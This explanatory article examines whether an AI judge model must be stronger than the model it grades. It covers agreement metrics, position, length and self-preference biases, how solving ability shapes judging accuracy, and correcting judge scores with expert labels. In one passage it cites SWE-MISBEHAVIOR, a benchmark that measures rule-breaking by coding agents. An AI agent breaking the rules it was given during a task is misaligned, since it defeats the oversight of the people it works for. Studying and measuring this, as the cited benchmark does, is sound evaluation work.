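# Judge strength and judge bias: whether a language model that grades another must be the stronger one, and what its size changes

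## What a judge model does and what "stronger" means

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores, compares or checks answers, usually those of another language model. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program cannot recognise a good essay, or even a correct number in unexpected wording.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes one such job in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as it stood in late 2026. The company gives models HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, and they answer in free text. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort, compares each answer with the answer key and returns yes or no. The company uses Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, to judge code. On HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 health conversations, the judge is still GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released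 in April 2025.

Whether a cheaper or older model can grade a newer one depends largely on the task, which is completely different when the judge has an answer key than when it has none. *Eigen-Agent* (2025), a paper on a question-answering system for science, reprints the official prompt for grading against an answer key, which it used with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, as judge. The prompt instructs the judge to extract the final answer, compare it with the correct one and "not attempt to solve the problem". A judge working this way has to recognize that 0.5 and one half are the same number, but it does not have to derive either.

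### Grading formats

A judge can score, compare or check. When it scores, it reads one answer and gives it a mark, say out of ten. When it compares, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. When it checks, it reads one answer and rules it right or wrong, though some checks allow more than two verdicts. The grading prompt of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, has the judge choose between correct, incorrect, partial answer and not attempted.

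Comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so twenty models make 190 pairs for every question. Scoring needs only one call per answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) says that scoring can miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative ones when the judge changes. Checking suits only questions with something definite to check, but rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, extend checking to long open answers. On GDP.pdf, where models answer from long professional documents, Luna judges 1,275 criteria one at a time, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Surge AI, which built the test, uses a different judge and feeds the documents in differently, so Artificial Analysis warns readers not to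 compare the two sets of scores directly.

Any of these formats can include a reference, which is a correct answer given to the judge alongside the one it is grading. Grading without a reference is called reference-free. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, treat the reference as a separate choice from the format. That approach is more useful here because a reference supplies knowledge the judge would otherwise need to have.

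The name "LLM-as-a-judge" and much of the early evidence come from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the people on 85% of votes, and the people agreed with one another on 81%. These results are the source of the often-repeated finding that a strong judge matches human preferences more than 80% of the time.

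That figure leaves out ties and rests on 859 of 1,343 votes. Including ties and the cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places lowers agreement to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs of very unequal models. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six graded models, so the study tested a judge only on models no stronger than itself and provides little evidence about a judge in GPT-4.1's position today.

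### Four meanings of "stronger"

A "stronger" judge can mean any of four things. The simplest is a judge with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers can vary judge size cleanly only where the maker publishes it, as Alibaba does for its Qwen3 models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge, the share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 68%, and most of the gain came between 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest judge did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%).

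Many commercial makers don't disclose their models' sizes. Buyers see only a product tier, marked by a suffix such as "mini" and a price. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in the spring of 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 81% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 70%, so the higher tier was more accurate within that maker's range. Across makers, price was a poor guide to accuracy. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 86% at $0.60 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input, while GPT-5.4 cost $2.50.

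Solving ability is how often a model answers the task itself correctly, and size does not determine it either. In August 2026, Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index of ability, one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. It tied with GPT-5.6 Luna at its maximum effort setting.

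Effort is the last of the four, because the same model can reason for longer before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions to judge, each in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told the same model to solve the problem independently before grading, it failed in only 6, though 20 trials is a small sample.

Reasoning also makes judges harder to compare. Norman and colleagues switched it off in seven of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, to keep the judges comparable, and they make no claim about how those models judge with it on. The open model GPT-oss 120B, which costs $0.15 per million tokens, scored 85% on JudgeBench, beating GPT-5.4. It is not listed among the models whose reasoning they switched off, so reasoning may explain some of its lead.

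A newer release of a judge model isn't necessarily bigger, but it can change several of these things at once, and outsiders can't tell which. Yang and colleagues tried four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series as judges. On the three sets of paired answers, neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Measuring a judge

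Evaluators measure a judge against ground-truth labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct because an expert, an answer key or a checking program supplied them. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match those labels. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. When the two graders are the judge and an expert whose labels count as the truth, accuracy and raw agreement are the same number.

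Both can flatter a judge badly. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. Overall accuracy hid this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was wrong in the first place. Rounded to 100 verdicts, a judge of that kind looks like this:

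| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89 | 3 | 92 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 91%. The true positive rate is 89 out of 92, or 97%. The true negative rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%, so the judge accepts three out of four wrong answers. A program that accepted every answer would reach 92% agreement, one point higher than this judge's.

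Cohen's kappa corrects for that sort of luck. It compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement $P_e$ that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the table, the expert accepts 92% of answers and the judge 95%, so by chance both would accept 87.4% and both would reject 0.4%. $P_e$ is therefore 0.878, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.26. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of software agents, repeats the usual labels for kappa: 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies that compared judges with human experts.

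The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the wrong feedback, more than any other judge that Jain and colleagues tried, but accepted only 83.8% of the correct feedback. On the 100 answers above, those rates would give a raw agreement of about 81%, ten points below the lenient judge in the table. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend taking the plain average of the true positive and true negative rates instead. That reverses the order, with Gemini at 69% and the lenient judge at 61%.

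When one label dominates, $P_e$ approaches 1 and a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators on one kind of violation and values just below zero on two other measures. It attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) replaced kappa with a similar measure, Scott's pi, because of kappa's theoretical flaws. Scott's pi also corrects for chance, and that correction is worth keeping because some of the paper's judges, all models from 2024 or earlier, had more than 90% raw agreement with humans but still gave a graded model a score more than 10 points away from the human one.

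The agreement rate and kappa should also be computed on the same items. On the questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels gives a kappa of about 0.77. Their agreement rate excludes ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. With a one-in-three chance of agreeing, the 2023 agreement rate with ties included, 66%, gives a kappa of 0.49, close to what they report for the better judges.

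### Random error and bias

Random error makes repeated measurements of the same thing vary, while bias shifts them all in the same direction. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences and link random error to reliability and bias to validity. Averaging over many verdicts reduces random error but not bias.

Zheng and colleagues named the biases that researchers have studied most since. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, which they called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers that are no better. The related style bias is a tendency to favour tone, formatting or confidence over substance. Self-preference, which they called "self-enhancement bias", is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over others'. They had too little data to determine whether GPT-4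 had this bias.

Leniency like that of the judge in the table is a bias too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what it does to a score. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, and TPR and TNR are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, the score that the judge reports will on average be

$$\theta \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{TNR})$$

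For the graded model in the table, which is right 92% of the time, this gives a score of 95%. A much worse model, right only half the time, would get 86%, so a true gap of 42 points shrinks to 9. Grading a million answers instead of a hundred would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for $\theta$, and Lee and colleagues estimate them from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. The calculation assumes that the judge treats both graded models alike. Jain and colleagues rely on the same assumption and call it a strong one.

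Asking the same judge again does not help much either if it repeats its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took majority votes from the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 judges, the correlation between the errors of repeated verdicts was at least 0.94, where 1 would mean that every repeat fails on the same items.

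Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts most consistently, scoring 0.992 out of 1, though they ran every judge at the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They also showed it each pair in both orders, so an even-handed judge would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

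## How judging accuracy depends on the judge's own solving ability

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes a search, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap "verification asymmetry". If it held for everything language models write, a small judge could grade a much larger model, and there would be little reason to pay for a strong judge.

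Many hard questions have no such shortcut. In one puzzle from the study, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two restores the original set, so the answer is 2/6, or one third. Unlike 83 × 97, this answer can't be checked with a single multiplication. A judge without a reference answer has to look for a mistake in the working, or solve the puzzle and compare the results. When GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, judged a correct solution from a model with 3 billion parameters, it agreed that two of the six possible draws were favourable, but wrongly gave the answer as one fifth and rejected the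 solution.

Zhou and colleagues call the second strategy "solve-and-match". If each question has one correct answer, the judge accepts a correct answer only when it has found the same one, so its true positive rate equals its solving rate. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, which is rare if the answer could be any number. A judge that solves half the problems would then accept half of the correct answers and reject almost all of the wrong ones, so its average accuracy across the two groups would be about 75%. That is well above its solving rate, even though its only skill at checking comes from solving.

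A judge's own mistakes lower its grading accuracy more on multiple-choice questions. If a judge always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer. When the graded model is also wrong, the two pick the same option about half the time, so the judge accepts about half of the wrong answers. Its average accuracy across correct and wrong answers is then about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues think this is why their judges scored below 50% on the hardest verbal reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

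Models don't reliably benefit from the asymmetry even where it should help them. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* compared how well several open and commercial models answered questions with how well they picked the best of their own earlier attempts, and found that they were not reliably better at picking.

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, ran a more controlled version of this comparison. Two models answered questions about a passage that contained all the information they needed, and each then judged its own answers, so missing knowledge could not explain a gap between answering and judging accuracy. On three of four benchmarks, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

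On those three benchmarks, the models would have judged more accurately by accepting every answer, because that would have matched their own answering accuracy. This may also help explain the exception, since a model that often answers wrongly gives its judge a lower accuracy to beat. Bandyopadhyay also examined attention, the weight that a model puts on each part of its input. The models attended to the passage three to five times less when judging than when answering, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging.

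Models may be better able to judge answers than their verdicts suggest. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes small models that answer poorly but whose internal activations still carry a strong signal about whether an answer is good. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to grade answers on reasoning benchmarks. Most developers, though, prompt a judge and read its verdict, and solving ability matters a good deal for judges used this way.

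### How closely solving and judging go together

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge first answered questions from three benchmarks, MATH500 (500 maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks with automatic tests). It then compared its own answers with those of seven graded models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o.

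The researchers counted only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so a judge could not score by preferring the better written of two correct answers. They averaged over the set $G$ of graded models:

$$\text{judging accuracy} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{\text{pairs with } g \text{ where the judge picks the right answer}}{\text{pairs with } g \text{ where exactly one answer is right}}$$

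Every judge saw each pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the result was a tie, which scored nothing.

Across the 11 judges, solving accuracy and judging accuracy had a correlation of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Solving accuracy therefore statistically accounts for about 63%, 50% and 81% of the variance in judging accuracy (the squares of the correlations). Chen and colleagues conclude that better solvers are generally better judges.

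The design exaggerates the link between solving and judging accuracy, however, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. If the graded model is right half the time and the two models make their mistakes independently, a judge that always picks its own answer without reading either one will have the same judging accuracy as solving accuracy. For example, if it solves 80% of the questions, it alone is right on 40% of them and the graded model alone is right on 10%, so it picks the right answer in 80% of the pairs with exactly one right answer. If it solves 40%, it scores 40%. Real judges are not that crude, but Chen and colleagues found that strong ones often stuck with their own answer when it was wrong.

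Judges that grade other models' answers avoid this problem. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judges, including Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, check single answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. Between models the trend was the same as before, with better solvers judging better. The researchers then asked whether a judge does better on the particular questions that it can answer, and at first it seemed to. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions that it answered correctly and 33% on the rest. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted.)

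A gap of that size can arise even if the judge has no knowledge. Questions that a strong judge fails are mostly questions that weaker models fail too. If 85% of the graded answers are right in one group of questions and 20% in the other, a program that accepts every answer has F1 scores of 92% and 33%. Lin and colleagues found that their judges did tend to accept too many answers. For example, the share of MMLU-Pro answers that Mistral Large 2 accepted was 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Judges generally did well when the graded answer was right, even on questions they had failed themselves, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that whether a judge can solve a question is only weakly correlated with whether it grades an answer to that question correctly.

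### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A fairer test always gives the judge one right answer and one wrong answer, so being lenient doesn't help it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *No Free Labels*, using 160 questions that finance professionals wrote from scratch and 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 set. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts labelled each of the 1,200 answers three times. They dropped the 14% of answers that got no clear verdict from the experts. Five of the six models then served as judges, choosing between two answers in one task and checking single answers in the other.

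The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa, when the judge had no reference answer. Questions the judge had itself answered correctly are shown separately from those it had not.

| Judge | Finance questions solved | Pairs, solved | Pairs, not solved | Single answers, solved | Single answers, not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
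| Phi-4 (14B) | 52% | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 36% | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Every judge agreed with the experts less on questions it could not answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o an expert's reference answer, its agreement on the pairs it had struggled with rose from 0.30 to 0.83, so its earlier low agreement came from lacking the answer and not simply from the questions being harder to grade.

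Size explains much less of the difference between judges here than solving ability does. Yi 1.5 has almost five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5 7B, but it solved fewer of the finance questions and was a much worse judge of pairs, even on the questions it could answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts about equally often on pairs from questions they had solved. GPT-4o did better on the finance set because it had solved more of the questions, 68% against Llama's 46%.

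A judge's accuracy depends even more on its solving ability when it is asked to solve the problem first. Krumdick and colleagues also gave GPT-4o its own answer as the reference. Its agreement on pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.86 where that answer was right and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 where it was wrong. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a GPT-4 judge improved on ten maths questions after solving them independently, since GPT-4 could solve those questions.

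JudgeBench, the set of 350 pairs on which GPT-5.4 scored 81% in the spring of 2026, is based on the same idea. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer by the same model, which removes most differences in style.

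GPT-4o scored 57% on these pairs, and only 51% with a simpler prompt. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts, Claude's score fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. The second set was harder in general, since all five judges scored lower on it, but Claude's score dropped by far the most.

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge them. Overall, each model's two scores were close: 55% solving and 57% judging for GPT-4o, and 65% and 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The averages conceal opposite results in maths and coding:

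| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

(The paper lists Llama's maths solving score as 63%, but it seems to have swapped that with the reasoning score. With 56 maths questions, 38 correct answers make 68%, and no whole number makes 63.27%.)

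Tan and colleagues take this to mean that errors in maths are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate. The coding result needs some caution because there were only 42 coding questions, and a judge got no credit if it changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. A judge that guessed but kept the same verdict after the swap would score 50%, while one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Gemini's 26% is therefore more likely to reflect verdicts that depended on order than a preference for broken code. The difficulty also did not last, as OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at its high effort setting in early 2025.

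Even overall judging scores close to the solving scores are a poor result, because a judge that solved each question, chose the matching answer and guessed whenever neither matched should comfortably beat its own solving rate. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro came near that, with 47% accuracy at judging and 40% at solving. GPT-4o beat its solving rate by 2 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B fell slightly short of theirs. The judges may have made the same mistakes that appeared in the answers they were judging, or lost points by contradicting themselves.

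### Problem difficulty and the strength of the graded model

How much solving ability helps a judge depends on the problem and on who wrote the answer, so a single correlation leaves out a lot. Zhou and colleagues varied the judge's solving ability, the problem and the model that wrote the answer. They used 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, and each of the 15 served both as a judge and as a graded model. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning questions.

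Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged across models. The judges checked eight of each model's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. They had no reference answer and wrote out some reasoning before marking each answer correct or incorrect. Only one of the 15 graded models was the judge itself, so self-preference could not explain the results as it could in Chen and colleagues' design.

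As problems became harder, judges of every family rejected more of the correct answers, which lowered their true positive rate. Their true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, showed no consistent trend.

The ball puzzle suggests why. To find out how common such cases were, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and looked at the ones GPT-4o had rejected. GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's reasoning alongside the correct answer and recorded whether GPT-4o had worked out a solution and, if so, whether that solution contained a mistake. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections, and the share fell as the problems became easier.

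Solving mistakes therefore explain a large minority of these rejections, and more if GPT-4.1-mini missed some. A judge's own answer can outweigh its assessment of the answer it is grading. In one logic question, the premises include that platypuses are mammals, and the task is to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The correct answer in the key is "uncertain", since no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B found the graded model's reasoning mostly correct but still rejected the answer "uncertain" because its own answer was "no".

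**Judges rejected a far smaller share of wrong answers (a lower true negative rate) when the graded model was stronger.** They accepted most correct answers from any model, with true positive rates mostly above 0.7. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every graded model had got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems.

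They attribute the drop to the kind of mistake that strong models make. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes add up to an even number. Its answer first treated 2 plus an odd prime as odd, then counted those cases as even and gave the probability as 100%. A judge can catch that contradiction without solving the problem. Across 98,782 wrong answers, contradictions, basic arithmetic slips and missing final answers became rarer as the graded models grew stronger. The stronger models' wrong answers were more often coherent arguments with an early mistake, such as an overlooked case, and a judge usually has to solve the problem properly to find it.

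The 68% and 17% figures may overstate the effect, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same maker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Still, Zhou and colleagues saw true negative rates fall for nearly all judges and in all three subjects, which a family effect alone can't explain.

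Judges may also respond to how competent an answer sounds. The eight judges in *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tended to choose the better maths model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers could predict 70% of the verdicts from simple features of the language, such as sequences of parts of speech, without considering the mathematics. Larger judges were generally more accurate in that study too.

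**How much a judge's solving ability mattered depended on the difficulty of the problem.** Averaged over all problems, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving accuracy, as in earlier work, though the pattern was less clear in verbal reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then split the problems by difficulty. They measured judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, on which guessing scores 50%.

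On medium problems, those solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium maths problems and judged answers with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about half of them reached roughly 70%. So even where the relationship was strongest, a lead of about 30 percentage points in solving came with a lead of only about 5 points in judging.

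On hard problems (those that 10% to 30% of attempts solved), by contrast, balanced accuracy in maths levelled off at around 65% after some early gains, and it hardly moved in the other two subjects. In the easier part of this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the maths problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged with an accuracy of about 70%. The researchers suspect that a judge has to solve problems of this kind reliably before it can judge them reliably. None of the models they tested solved them reliably.

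On easy problems, differences in solving ability no longer explained differences in judging accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. A judge that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. A stronger judge can therefore still be useful on easy problems, but testing how well it solves them won't show this.

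Most of these models answered without long reasoning. When the researchers turned on reasoning in two Qwen3 judges, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the true negative rate also rose as the problems became easier, and it still fell as the graded model became stronger. The main patterns for problem difficulty and the strength of the graded model also held with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with two other prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

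### When a larger judge helps on difficult reasoning

A larger judge helps most when it can solve problems that the smaller judge can't and when the graded model makes mistakes that the larger judge can recognise. If either condition fails, the extra size may help very little.

Developers often use a judge as a filter, generating many answers with the graded model and discarding those the judge marks as wrong. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right to begin with. If a graded model is right 60% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones raises the share that are right to 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the judge rejects only a fifth of the wrong answers, the gain is 3 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on the true negative rate, the share of wrong answers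 the judge rejects, which falls when the graded model is strong.

In Lu and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges, larger models consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but their rate of accepting wrong ones varied erratically with size and often rose. Judges gained the most from filtering the answers of another model family, so a judge from a different family is a sensible choice on any budget. They gained the least from filtering their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. The researchers suggest that newer reasoning models already do much of the checking while they solve a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

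Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for maths answers. GPT-4o was clearly the better filter on problems of medium difficulty and on answers from weak or middling models. Qwen2.5-7B came close to GPT-4o on the easiest problems, on the hardest ones and on answers from strong models. This supports using the cheaper judge in those cases, but mostly because neither judge helped much. Even with GPT-4o, the gain there was at most about 10 percentage points. Most answers to the easy problems were already right, and both judges were unreliable on the hardest ones.

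Filtering answers with a strong judge can close most of the gap between a small graded model and a larger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Google's Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. On the same problems, GPT-4o averaged 193 tokens to check an answer and 482 to write one. Qwen3-4B was already right 93.8% of the time without help, and using GPT-4o as a filter raised that to 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o working alone.

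"Hard" in these results means hard for models of 2024 and early 2025, and the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found should move as models improve. JudgeBench shows how quickly that can happen. GPT-4o scored 57%, only a little better than guessing. Within the Llama 3.1 family, scores rose from 41% at 8 billion parameters to 52% at 70 billion and 57% at 405 billion, so the last 5 points took nearly six times as many parameters. By early 2025, o3-mini scored 71% at low effort, 77% at medium and 81% at high. In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported 86% for Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning switched off, though their procedure may have differed in detail. A judge's solving ability has clearly mattered more on these pairs than its number of parameters.

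Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers find out which case they are in by testing both judges on a sample of problems with known answers. Each judge grades a balanced mix of right and wrong attempts, and the developers compare the judges' balanced accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on half of their problems, the two judges were nearly level on the hardest ones, and GPT-4o was well ahead on those one step easier. On the other half, using GPT-4o instead of the other judge made little difference on the hardest problems and a substantial difference on the rest of the hard ones.

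## Scoring and ranking a model that is better than its judge

A newly released model may well be better than every model available to grade it. To avoid paying experts to label all of its answers, developers often have a judge grade thousands of them and experts label only a few hundred. They then use the expert labels to measure the judge's error and correct the score it gives. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this method can save at most half of the expert labels if the judge is no more accurate than the graded model.

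Weak judges do better at ranking two models than at scoring them, because the ranking can be right even if both scores are wrong.

### Correcting a judge's score with expert labels

The calculation describes a judge and a graded model with three numbers. The graded model's true score, $b$, is the share of its answers that are correct. The judge's true positive rate is $p$ and its true negative rate is $q$. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the score that the judge reports on average, and subtracting $b$ from it leaves the judge's bias:

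$$\text{bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

Accepting wrong answers raises the score, and rejecting correct answers lowers it. Suppose the graded model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 88% of correct answers ($p = 0.88$) and rejects 58% of wrong ones ($q = 0.58$). Out of every 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepts 4.2 and wrongly rejects 10.8, so it reports a score of 83.4% instead of 90%.

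To estimate this bias, experts label a random sample of $n$ answers that the judge has also graded. The developers take the average difference between the two sets of verdicts and add it to the judge's average over a much larger number, $N$, of unlabelled answers:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

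Here $s$ is 1 if the expert accepts the answer and 0 if not, and $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict in the same form. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In the example, the correction would add about 6.6 points and bring the score back to 90%. The corrected score is right on average however biased the judge is, even if we don't know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

For any particular sample, though, the correction can be far off, because it is estimated from only $n$ labels. More verdicts from the judge would not make it more precise. The judge in the example disagrees with the experts on 15% of answers, which makes its bias harder to estimate than the graded model's score. With 1,000 labels, the corrected score would be about as precise as a plain average of 620 labels, so the developers would do better to average all 1,000 labels and ignore the judge.

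They can still benefit from the judge by relying on it less. The best estimate is a weighted average of the corrected score and the plain average of the labels, with about 30% of the weight on the corrected score for this judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, when the labelled answers are a random sample, no other unbiased method gives a more precise estimate from the same yes-or-no verdicts.

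### The limit on what a judge can save

With the best weighting, the benefit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. However many answers the judge grades, $n$ labels are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where

$$\rho^2 = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{(p-m)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

and $m$ is the score that the judge reports on average. The table works this out for three judges grading the same model, which is right 90% of the time.

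| $p$ | $q$ | Score reported | Agreement with experts | $\rho^2$ | 1,000 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.58 | 83.4% | 85.0% | 0.14 | 1,160 |
| 0.89 | 1.00 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 89.2% | 97.2% | 0.72 | 3,600 |

With 1,000 labels and no judge, the 95% margin of error on the score is about 1.9 percentage points. The judge with 85% agreement reduces it to 1.7 points, and the one with 97.2% agreement reduces it to 1.0.

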